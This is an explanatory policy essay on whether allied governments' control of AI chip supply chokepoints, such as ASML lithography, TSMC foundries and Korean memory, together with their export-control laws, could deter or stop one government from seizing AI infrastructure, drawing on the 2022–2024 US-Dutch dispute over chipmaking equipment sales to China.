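# Can allied control of AI chokepoints stop one government from seizing AI infrastructure?

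## Who controls each step of AI chip production, and what seizure would mean

Advanced artificial intelligence systems run on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The chips supply computing power, or compute, which a company needs both to train a model and to run it for users. No single country can make these chips. A processor designed by American engineers depends on Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. At several steps in production, a buyer refused by the main supplier has no alternative. Economists call such a step a chokepoint, meaning that it has few suppliers, no ready substitute and high barriers to entry.

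*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this concentration with that of the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls civilian goods with possible weapons uses. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

Governments have mostly used the concentration of chip production against China. The United States restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023. But the allies also depend on one another. The Netherlands could perhaps keep machines from American factories as it does from Chinese ones. Countries that helped build AI infrastructure might therefore obstruct a government that tried to seize it against their wishes. Whether they would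 depends largely on who controls each step of production and what the law lets them do with that control.

### From design software to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs many of the world's AI chips. Its engineers lay out the circuits of a data-centre processor in electronic design automation software. Two other Californian companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for this software. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counts it among the inputs that only the United States and its allies can supply, but recommends controlling it only as a fallback to controls on machines and materials.

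A lithography machine then uses light to project the chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine in the world. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print the coarser layers, and in that market ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. EUV machines depend on parts from several countries. According to Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, the optics come from Zeiss in Germany, the light source from an ASML division in San Diego that grew out of an American firm, and other precision components from the United States, Japan and Taiwan. Less than 1 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than 32 billion euros came from Europe.

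Chipmaking also requires photomasks, the stencils that carry the pattern, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that receives it. CSET treats both as chokepoints. Japanese companies lead in photoresist, and Japan also makes a lot of other chipmaking equipment. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) reported that about half of Japan's equipment sales in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China. The allies do not have the same control over raw materials. *Navigating the great game of chokepoints* (Teer, de Ruijter and Rademaker, 2024) puts China's share of rare-earth refining at around 90 per cent. In December 2024, Beijing also banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

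Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing through the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5 per cent of world foundry revenue, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That figure includes cheap, older kinds of chip. For advanced chips alone, CSIS put TSMC's share above 90 per cent in early 2025. Its lead may have narrowed a little since. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought devices of the newest generation, 2-nanometre, to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. Customers would still find it hard to switch because of TSMC's scale. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twelve times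 that of Samsung's foundry business, and customers had already booked all of TSMC's capacity on the processes that AI chips use.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. In the second quarter of 2026, the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung held 50 and 33 per cent of that market, and the American company Micron held 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had held 64 per cent a year earlier, but Samsung gained more than SK Hynix lost, so South Korea's combined share rose from 79 to 83 per cent.

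Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a single base. TSMC leads here too, with a process called CoWoS. Supply is tight, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. In *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) expected packaging orders to help lift TSMC's share of a broader market that includes packaging and testing to 44 per cent in 2026.

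The finished module goes into a server, and the server goes into a data centre, very often one owned by an American company on American soil. No foreign licensing office controls this last step. The host state, meaning the country where the equipment is located, has police and courts with power over it, while the suppliers have contracts and some control over the next delivery.

### Who can refuse an export licence

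ASML is a private company, so the Dutch government can stop its shipments only through export law. The same is true of the other firms in the chain and their governments. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the fullest comparison of these laws, sorts export controls into four kinds: controls on listed items, on particular customers, on particular uses, and on services such as technical support. The United States uses all four freely, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its allies can all control listed items, but their powers over customers, uses and services are mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses.

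The table, drawn from CSIS, lists each country's licensing office and the grounds on which its government can control an item that no international agreement covers.

| Government | Licensing office | Grounds for controlling an extra item | List of restricted customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Central Import and Export Office | Public security or human rights, under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | None |
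| Germany | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control | Essential security interests, disturbance to foreign relations, public order or security | None |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | The export would obstruct international peace and security | Mainly weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy | Other countries control the item in an "equivalent" arrangement (since August 2024) | UN sanctions |
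| Taiwan | International Trade Administration | The item is on its list of strategic high-tech goods | Its own entity list |
| United States | Bureau of Industry and Security | National security or foreign policy | The Entity List, which covers many Chinese AI and chip firms |

Legislators wrote the allies' legal grounds for export controls with weapons and terrorism in mind, and CSIS examined them only as tools against China. No government has used them against a partner that has seized data centres. A Dutch minister could still argue that an AI monopoly in one leader's hands threatens public security or human rights, and the German wording on foreign relations is even looser. South Korea seems least able to act, because its trade law ties its control list to what other countries have agreed. A separate statute requires ministry approval for exports of 76 listed technologies, but it protects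 industrial know-how and may not stop shipments of finished memory chips.

Germany also has less control than its place in the chain suggests. Zeiss delivers its mirrors to ASML within the EU, where only a short list of highly sensitive goods needs a licence to cross a border. German officials told CSIS that EU members and other allies are in effect exempt from controls on the items on Germany's national list. In practice, the mirrors leave Europe in ASML's machines, which are exported under Dutch licences.

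Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese controls name China. In 2023 the Dutch trade minister called the policy "country-neutral", with each application judged on the product, its use, the end-user and the destination. A footnote in BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* records that Japan added advanced DUV lithography to its control list for all regions in July 2023. On paper, both governments can therefore refuse a shipment to the United States under the same rules they apply to shipments to China.

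How fast they could do it depends on whether the item is already on the control list. Adding an item through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country agreement on arms and dual-use goods, requires consensus among members, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The EU's own list takes about a year to update, according to CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield*. National action is faster but still takes months. The Netherlands and Japan both announced new equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan didn't begin enforcing its rules until July, and the Netherlands until September. Chinese firms stockpiled in the meantime, importing $5 billion of equipment in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. If an item already needs a licence, however, an official can simply decline the next application. The Dutch government used its licensing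 power in 2019 to withdraw ASML's licence to send its most advanced machines to China.

BIS can act much faster. It published new rules against Russia less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

The European Union as a body has very little control over chip exports. The European Commission concedes that it lacks the legal power to impose uniform export controls. Member states issue the licences, and EU sanctions need a unanimous vote. Europe's leverage over chips therefore depends mostly on the Dutch cabinet.

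Allied governments need more than legal authority to impose controls. According to CSIS, they also need the staff and money to enforce them, and the political will. CSIS points out that the Netherlands and Japan used old laws for their 2023 controls, so a lack of authority cannot fully explain why they had waited. Will is the hardest of the three to judge for a clash with Washington, because the evidence all comes from cases in which Washington wanted the controls. Casteels observes that the Netherlands has restrained ASML only under American pressure.

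### How American rules follow goods abroad

Two American rules apply to products that foreign companies make abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a product falls under American export controls if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, as CISA's *De minimis Regulation* explains. The threshold is usually 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for products going to a few countries under embargo. Content counts as controlled if it would itself need a licence for the same destination, and exporters use its fair market value to calculate the share, according to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*.

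Suppose a Korean company sells a $10 million machine to a buyer in a third country, and $1.5 million of that value is controlled American parts. That 15 per cent share is below the usual threshold, so the United States cannot control the sale. It could if the parts were worth $3 million. For certain items BIS applies no threshold, so any controlled American content brings the product under its jurisdiction.

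The foreign direct product rule applies American controls to a foreign product if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose key equipment was. The Korean machine could therefore fall under the rule even if it contained no American parts. BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). CSIS reads this version as covering any machine of a listed type that contains even one American-origin chip, including any chip whose maker used American machines. That covers practically every chip in the world. So if the Korean machine contains an ordinary controller chip from a Taiwanese factory, Washington can require a licence to sell it to a buyer in China. The same update covered Korean high-bandwidth memory, even when sold directly from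 South Korea, because American officials judged that Seoul had no equivalent controls. A bill now before Congress would extend the rule's reach over ASML. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government considers this the wrong way to treat a partner.

No ally has anything comparable, which makes their chokepoints less useful. Dutch law covers the machine that ASML ships to Taiwan but not the chips that TSMC makes with it, so the Dutch government cannot forbid TSMC to sell those chips to an American buyer. Japan had a similar problem in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, where the rule did not apply. China, however, has copied the American approach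 in its 2024 export regulation, which lets Beijing control foreign goods that are the direct product of Chinese technology.

### What unilateral capture means

Unilateral capture occurs when one government, or a faction within it, takes sole control of AI infrastructure that others had a say in or relied on. The term covers situations that have little in common for a supplier.

In the most familiar kind of seizure, a national leader commandeers the data centres and AI companies at home. An emergency order or a squad of soldiers would be enough, and the leader could then use the models to surveil opponents or wage war. Teer and colleagues distinguish the supplies a society needs to maintain its existing digital functions from those it needs to expand them. Here, foreign suppliers control the leader's ability to expand, but they have far less influence over the chips already installed, apart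 from repairs and replacements.

A host state can also shut out its partners while its own companies carry on as before. Something like this happened in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic, an American AI company, cut foreign users off from its strongest models. Casteels recounts that Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks, until Washington lifted the restrictions after negotiations with the company. The case was mild because the cut-off was short and Europeans had not been promised any say over the models they relied on. Still, it took only one directive to one company, and Casteels mentions no allied government playing a part in ending the restrictions. Partners in this position do have one advantage over the foreign suppliers of a leader who seizes power at home. They are harmed directly, so they don't need to be persuaded that the matter concerns them.

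Seizure would be least visible if a new government inherited the means of control from its predecessor. Belfield, for example, proposes a registry of advanced chips with unique identifiers, perhaps followed by control features on the chips themselves, and would allow only developers who submit to oversight to acquire large numbers of them. A government might build this system in good faith, to keep dangerous AI away from careless users. Its successor would take over the registry, the licensing power and any kill switch (a mechanism that lets an authorised party shut down chips or a data centre remotely) on its first day in office, and nobody would need to break a law. Suppliers may never see a clear moment to refuse a licence.

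A check on any of these can work in three ways. It can deter a leader who is considering a seizure, stop a seizure that has begun, or penalise one afterwards by making the new owner poorer or weaker than before. People who say that supply chains "constrain" a government often don't say which of these they mean, though the three have very different requirements.

Deterrence needs a threat that the leader knows about beforehand and believes. It may not require any action, since Teer and colleagues stress that a supplier can exert influence without withholding anything or even threatening to. To stop a seizure, allies would have to act within days or weeks at most and have some hold over machines that are already working. Penalties can be slower. A Dutch export control that takes six months to enter into force comes far too late to stop a takeover of data centres, and even an immediate refusal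 to ship an EUV machine affects a chip factory first and the supply of chips only later. That refusal could still be a severe penalty. A foreseeable penalty may also deter, but only if the leader cares about the years in which it would take effect. A leader who needs the infrastructure for six months, to win an election or a war, has little reason to care about those years.

There are four main views on how much protection allied chokepoints offer. Some argue that mutual dependence already restrains every government, because seizing AI infrastructure puts at risk the foreign supplies needed to keep that infrastructure up to date. Others argue that Washington can override its allies, since its laws reach further and they have more to lose from a break. A third group, including Belfield, wants the allies to build shared control deliberately, through joint institutions that prevent any member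 from running the most powerful systems alone. Sceptics of that plan answer that shared control only slows governments that act together, and protects nobody once the partners agree on the abuse.

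## The view that mutual dependence already restrains every government

People who think that mutual dependence already protects AI infrastructure start from how companies make chips. The inputs are complements, which means that a manufacturer needs all of them together and can't make up for a missing one with more of another. Economists often write this kind of production as a minimum:

output = min(processors, memory, packaging, ...)

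A country with enough processors for ten million finished modules, packaging for eight million and memory for two million can build only two million. If its memory supplier stops shipping, it can build none, however many processors it has.

Every sole supplier can therefore block new production, however small its share of the final price. A government that seized AI infrastructure would need the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all to keep selling. If each had a one-in-five chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. In reality, all four would get the same news and face the same American pressure, so their decisions would probably not be independent. If they always made the same choice, the chance would be 20 per cent, which might still worry a cautious leader.

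The more capable the AI a government seizes, the more a cut-off of chip supplies could hurt it. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers (states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight) to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, because these industries are highly complementary to powerful AI. On this reasoning, a government that seized more capable models would gain more from extra chips to run them on.

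Few suppliers have a complete veto, though. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a supplier's power rises disproportionately as it approaches full control of an input. At 95 per cent, the buyer has almost no alternative, but at 85 per cent it has enough alternatives that the supplier's leverage fades quickly. ASML has near-full control of EUV machines. South Korea, with 83 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory market, doesn't have that kind of leverage, at least over the United States, because Washington could order Micron to serve the seized data centres first, even though Micron couldn't supply the whole market.

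Inputs are also a little more replaceable than the formula implies. Van der Lugt (2024) explains in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* that a factory without the best tools can still make a highly advanced chip by repeating the production steps, but can't mass-produce it that way.

### Weaponized interdependence

Clayton and colleagues trace the academic study of how trade creates political power to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1945 described how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Hirschman argued that trade can benefit both sides unequally, and that this inequality gives one side power over the other.

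*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to whole networks. Businesses seeking efficiency tend to converge on a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining a hub that many others already use. SWIFT, the messaging service behind international bank payments, began in the 1970s as a project of European and American banks that feared depending on a rival system from a New York bank. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. Its founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, but governments could use the network for other purposes. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

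To use a network hub against other countries, a government needs both physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give it orders. In the cases that Farrell and Newman studied, the United States could collect data passing through American internet companies, but it had no institution that could make those companies cut other countries off. SWIFT had its headquarters near Brussels, but the EU could control it only when all the member states agreed on formal sanctions. Where several states hold the hubs between them, the theory predicts that they may have to coordinate.

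By this standard, the Dutch government is fairly well placed because it has jurisdiction over ASML and an office that already licenses the company's exports. The US government seems to have gained some of the power over AI companies that it lacked over internet companies, judging by its directive to Anthropic in June 2026.

Farrell and Newman argue that only the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China can get the full benefits of weaponized interdependence, though other states may be able to play a disruptive role. Writers who apply the theory to smaller states give that disruptive role much more weight. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) hold that ASML gives Europe "great leverage" in chip supply. Ghori, in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, goes further and argues that the United States doesn't control the most important lever in its contest with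 China.

This extension is fairly reasonable, because discouraging a seizure takes less control than extracting concessions, which is what a great power uses its hubs to do. A supplier only has to make the seized infrastructure worth less, and disruption may be enough. But a small state can usually make only one kind of threat. The Netherlands has an excellent one, and the United States could respond with several. According to Clayton and colleagues, threats work better in combination, and a power that controls finance, technology and trade can threaten to disrupt all three at once.

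How long a chokepoint lasts also matters, and a map of the network may not show this. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains*, a case study of American controls on the Chinese company Huawei, criticizes the network approach for this reason and recommends studying the production chain itself. A supplier with few connections may be very hard to replace, while a central supplier may have a competitor a year behind it.

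A seizure could also drive allies away over time, even if no government refused a licence. Farrell and Newman think that the United States is most likely to lose its network power through the defection of its allies, since they control other key nodes or could credibly build alternatives. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant power can gain by binding itself to limits, because partners who trust those limits won't spend money on reducing their dependence. An American government that seized infrastructure its allies relied on would give all of them a reason to reduce theirs. That might matter to a president who thinks in decades. *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman's 2025 follow-up to their theory in Foreign Affairs, describes other countries already using economic chokepoints against the United States.

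### Linked chokepoints as a deterrent to war

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) go further and claim that this kind of dependence helps to deter a war over Taiwan. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a good reason to invade, because it would capture a working industry. But TSMC needs foreign suppliers, and without them an invader would get factories that produce nothing. By contrast, when Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War, it could take the oil. Pham and Scholten call the chip supply chain a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields.

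Supporters of this view cite a peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). It uses qualitative comparative analysis to identify which combinations of conditions accompanied escalation or its absence in international crises. Overall, the study found that complex supply chains had a pacifying effect. But the cases are crises between states, so they offer no direct evidence about how a government treats data centres on its own soil.

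The argument is much weaker when the aim is to restrain an ally's own government. China would be invading for factories, which need a steady flow of foreign parts and materials. A leader who takes over data centres at home gets chips that have already passed every chokepoint. The United States also has chokepoints of its own. Synopsys, Cadence, Micron and the ASML division that makes the EUV light source are all there, so if allies refused to supply Washington, it could refuse to supply them. Production might then stop for everybody, which gives the allied suppliers as well as Washington a reason to hold back.

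Pham and Scholten write that ASML and TSMC have reportedly developed a kill switch that can remotely disable already-delivered advanced lithography machines after a hostile takeover. The switch would stop a chip factory but leave existing data centres running.

New factories in the United States raise a further difficulty for this view. Pham and Scholten approve of TSMC's plant in Arizona, which spreads risk while the rest of the supply chain stays dispersed among allies, but they oppose copying the whole chain in the United States. That distinction makes sense for Taiwan's defence, but even the Arizona plant weakens the restraint on Washington, because it moves part of Taiwan's contribution onto American territory.

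The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only as long as leaders expect it to continue. A government that expects to lose its foreign chips whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Suppliers would therefore have to convince it both that they would stop shipping after a seizure and that they would keep shipping if there were none. Every unrelated trade dispute makes the second harder to believe.

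### Advice to become indispensable

Some policy institutes have turned the theory into advice. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends specialisation as one of four routes for middle powers that want some control over their AI. The other three are to align with a great power, pool resources with similar countries, or mix suppliers. A country that specialises picks one or two niches where it is already strong, invests in them and tries to become indispensable. It should also be able to block foreign takeovers like Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a British AI company, for more than $500 million. Chatham House also suggests trading the specialised product for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute. The country would then have something definite to lose if a government seized the AI infrastructure, and so a clearer reason to respond.

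The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) gives similar but more guarded advice. It proposes "leverage as deterrence" for countries in the Dutch position. Such a country would preserve its chokepoint within a coalition of allies and avoid using it routinely, since every use encourages buyers to develop a substitute.

The think tank Bruegel calls the approach "sovereignty through indispensability". Casteels objects that it assumes Europe can act as one on export controls. For example, Van der Lugt writes that when American pressure on ASML was growing, the largest EU members were more worried about American subsidies that threatened their carmakers. They saw ASML as something to trade for relief, even though the world depended on it.

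It is uncertain how well any of this works. *Challenges to Chokepoints* defines leverage as the ability to alter or constrain the decisions of leading powers, and notes that nobody had tested empirically how much of it middle powers have. The advice also has a different goal from preventing a seizure of AI infrastructure. A country may become indispensable enough to secure a good price or early access to a model and still be unable to stop a partner from taking over a data centre.

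### From a veto to a restraint

Allies can cut off the supply of new chips, but the chips already installed keep working. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the general point that chokepoint power depends on inventories and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as on market share. A leader with a large stock of chips has time to negotiate, or to achieve the purpose of the seizure.

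The veto is also hard to direct at one country. Dutch law doesn't cover the chips that TSMC makes with ASML's machines. To keep those chips from an American buyer, the Dutch government would have to cut off TSMC's supply of machines, which would punish Taiwan for something Washington did, or persuade Taipei to withhold the chips itself. Suppliers further from the finished chip need more cooperation from the countries in between, so the assumption that one refusal is enough overstates the smaller suppliers' power.

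The leader must also believe the threat, which would be very expensive to carry out. ASML sells only about 40 of its most advanced machines a year, at $220 million or more each, to a handful of customers. Sim and colleagues think that cutting off one of its few main markets would, in the extreme, probably cause the company to collapse. The leader could easily doubt that the Netherlands would carry out a threat that might destroy its most valuable industrial asset, particularly when the seizure has not yet harmed anyone there.

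Companies would also have to carry out the threat, and their interests differ from those of their governments. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a great power that can pressure either one, as when the United States tries to stop ASML's sales to China by pressuring ASML or the Dutch cabinet. In the model, the great power threatens to withhold an input. Each firm compares its profit from that input with the cost of obeying, and ignores how its choice affects other firms. The government considers those effects, which makes it harder to coerce. But it is also responsible for the whole economy, so the great power can use its leverage over one industry to change what happens in another.

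The same reasoning applies to a demand that ASML keep shipping. ASML would weigh the American parts and sales it could lose, but it would not profit from the public benefit of restraining a foreign leader. A Dutch export ban would require the company to stop shipping. Washington could then pressure the Dutch cabinet by threatening the industries that depend most on the United States.

Suppliers would first have to notice the seizure, and the panopticon effect gives them little help. ASML knows which factories order its machines and TSMC knows who orders its chips, but it is the American companies running the data centres that can see how customers use them. Orders might not change after a takeover. A takeover through an inherited chip registry would also be harder to notice than one by soldiers, which would be on the news within the hour.

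Suppliers might also disagree about whether a takeover was justified. For example, an American president might take charge of the largest data centres under emergency powers during a crisis with China and promise to return them in ninety days. The Japanese government might consider this prudent while the Dutch government considered it an abuse. A sole supplier could in principle act on its own judgement, but it would face the retaliation alone.

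Pham and Scholten say that their mechanism can work against measures short of invasion if policymakers credibly signal which decisions will trigger retaliation and which reversals they will reward. Such signals are much easier to give about a blockade of Taiwan than about an emergency order in Washington. Allied governments would have to decide beforehand how much control, over whose data centres and for how long, amounts to a seizure, and then tell the United States. A president could reasonably doubt that they would ever apply a vague definition, but he could stay just within a precise one, for example by giving up control after eighty-nine days if the limit were ninety.

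## The view that Washington can override its allies

A president has some evidence for doubting an allied threat. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML selling its better DUV machines to China. The sales were worth a lot to ASML, and the Dutch government would not have restricted them so soon on its own. The Netherlands controlled one of the strongest chokepoints any ally has, yet it gave way on most points. People who think Washington can override its allies expect much the same if an ally objects to a seizure of AI infrastructure.

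*Challenges to Chokepoints* is the closest study of that dispute. Its author, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments over a few weeks to find out whether Dutch control of ASML had changed or constrained any American decision. The study treats ASML as a "most likely" case, one where the theory has the best chance of holding. ASML's only competitor in immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, is Nikon. Canon has worked for years on an alternative to EUV that stamps the circuit onto the wafer, but the stamps still wear out too quickly. If even ASML gave the Dutch no leverage, a country with a weaker chokepoint is unlikely to have any.

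The evidence is limited, since the published text is a preview of a longer paper and does not name the officials it quotes. All of them had left government, and the Americans were describing their own conduct, so they may have remembered loyalty to allies more readily than fear of them. ASML is the most favourable case only in the strength of its chokepoint, because it is based in the Netherlands, a cautious trading country under American military protection. A government with a weaker chokepoint but more appetite for risk might get further.

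### From the October 2022 controls to the December 2024 rules

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment. It had consulted its allies but acted alone, which CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes as a major diplomatic gamble. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could keep selling to China while American ones lost business. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, called the losses a "down payment" and said they showed allies that the United States had "skin in the game".

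The Dutch had long complained that American tools for etching and depositing material helped Chinese factories manage without EUV. According to van der Lugt, Washington added etching tools to the October controls only after Dutch companies objected. That may be a small sign of Dutch influence, but *Challenges to Chokepoints* gives it little weight, arguing that Washington would not have imposed the controls unless it expected them to set back Chinese chip production.

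In November 2022, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States could not simply impose its wishes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised DUV machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House the following January. Later that month, national security adviser Jake Sullivan reached a deal with the Dutch that neither government published. Fortune (2023) reported that the White House spokesman wouldn't confirm the deal. Japan joined the talks. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* describes a worry in both countries that foreign competitors would take any Chinese business they gave up, and that their own companies would lose their technical lead over time.

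The Dutch controls, published in June 2023, required a licence to export immersion DUV machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how accurately a machine lines up each layer of a chip with the one below, and lower is better. The controls covered ASML's three best DUV models.

The Dutch government gave ASML licences to keep shipping until January 2024, so the company didn't have to stop selling at once. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

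The interviews suggest that this delay was less of a Dutch negotiating success than it looks. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the controls in advance, but the Americans had not expected licences for so many machines. One former US official said that the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the matter with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, and the Dutch revoked licences for two of the models the following January.

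The size of the sales surprised the Dutch government too. Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person, and a former US official recalled that Wennink responded to American criticism by blaming the government. Interviewees counted ASML's close relations with the Dutch state among the sources of Dutch strength, but those relations were evidently not close enough to keep ministers informed about sales to China. Cutting off supplies to the United States would strain them far more.

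In October 2023, the United States extended its controls to ASML's older machines, with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) set the de minimis threshold for these machines at zero if the buyer meant to use them for advanced chips, so any American content brought them under American jurisdiction. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had put the same machines on its own control list. The Dutch could therefore avoid the American licence requirement only by imposing their own.

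The Netherlands expanded its export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment in September 2024. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), trade minister Reinette Klever gave security as the reason, and the government stressed that it was not banning exports.

The foreign direct product rules of December 2024, the last American rules of the period, followed the same pattern. BIS exempted equipment shipped from listed partner countries and from any country with equivalent controls, unless the exporter had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), The Asia Group told clients to expect new Dutch and Japanese controls in exchange for the exemptions. ASML machines re-exported from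 countries without an exemption were still subject to American export controls.

Under the exemptions, ASML still applies to a Dutch office for export licences, and that office could legally approve a sale that Washington would refuse. But Washington had largely decided which machines need a licence. *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease, 2025) notes that neither the Netherlands nor Japan ever matched every American control. For example, neither stopped its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories. So "override" slightly overstates what happened. Washington took nearly two years to get most of what it wanted, and did so by making refusal worse for its allies than agreement.

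### Why Washington waited

The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start. One former official interviewed for *Challenges to Chokepoints* said this would have been very easy, and another called the rule a "pistol on the table". If American officials had held back because they feared losing access to ASML's machines, the dispute would be good evidence that mutual dependence restrains Washington.

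None of the former US officials gave Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay. They knew the Dutch controlled a chokepoint, but they seem to have made their decisions without worrying that the Dutch would use it.

Some had worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, leaving the United States with less control in future. Many of the companies that commented on the October 2022 controls publicly warned BIS about this "design out" problem, and BIS replied that it had refined the rules to reduce it. The risk of such redesigns gives allies a weak form of leverage that doesn't require any government to retaliate but takes years to work.

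The main reason was concern for alliances. Biden had come to office promising to repair them, and Sullivan has said of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them". Several of the former officials later regretted their patience, partly because ASML shipped so many machines to China in 2023. One said, "I think we probably should have gone all out earlier on".

### American technology in Dutch machines

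*Challenges to Chokepoints* explains the Dutch position using the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which other states and companies must operate. Strange thought that information-rich work, such as design, tends to carry more of this power than manufacturing because it determines what manufacturers can make. The United States leads in chip design and chip design software, so nearly everyone else in the industry builds on American work.

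ASML does too, and its monopoly partly began with American permission. In 1996, Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium to fill the gap. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, but ASML was allowed to join and received a licence to manufacture EUV machines. Two years later, it completed its purchase of Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and was then the only lithography company with access to the American patents. It still makes EUV machines under the Energy Department's licence.

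ASML's American subsidiary Cymer builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. A laser hits 50,000 tiny droplets of tin a second, twice each, and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius so that they give off EUV light. Each source has more than 450,000 components. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops the instruments that find defects at this scale, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The machines also run on chips that American companies designed with American software.

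Washington therefore has several ways to stop ASML from selling its machines, such as withholding light sources or requiring an American licence for each finished machine. But it can't use these measures to make ASML deliver a machine to a factory in Arizona. If the Dutch were already refusing to supply the United States, an embargo on light sources would make the American shortage worse. Cymer also depends on lasers from Trumpf, a German company, so even the light source isn't wholly American. Structural power explains very well why the Dutch can't sell to China against American wishes, but it explains less about what would happen if they refused to sell to the United States.

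The outcome of that contest would depend on which side could bear more damage. *Challenges to Chokepoints* calls a Dutch cut-off of EUV machines "mutually assured destruction at best", even before the United States retaliates in other areas. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj concedes that the Netherlands may have the upper hand in one field, but considers it "outgunned" once finance, cloud computing and American military protection are counted. A cut-off might also damage ASML's technology, because the company stays ahead partly by working closely with its leading customers and learning from their data. On this account, having ASML has exposed the Dutch to more pressure.

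### Three conditions for leverage

According to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a middle power needs to meet three conditions to get real leverage from a chokepoint:

1. It controls an asset that the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing access to the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. It can withstand escalation for as long as the dispute matters, both in the same industry and in other areas such as finance or security.

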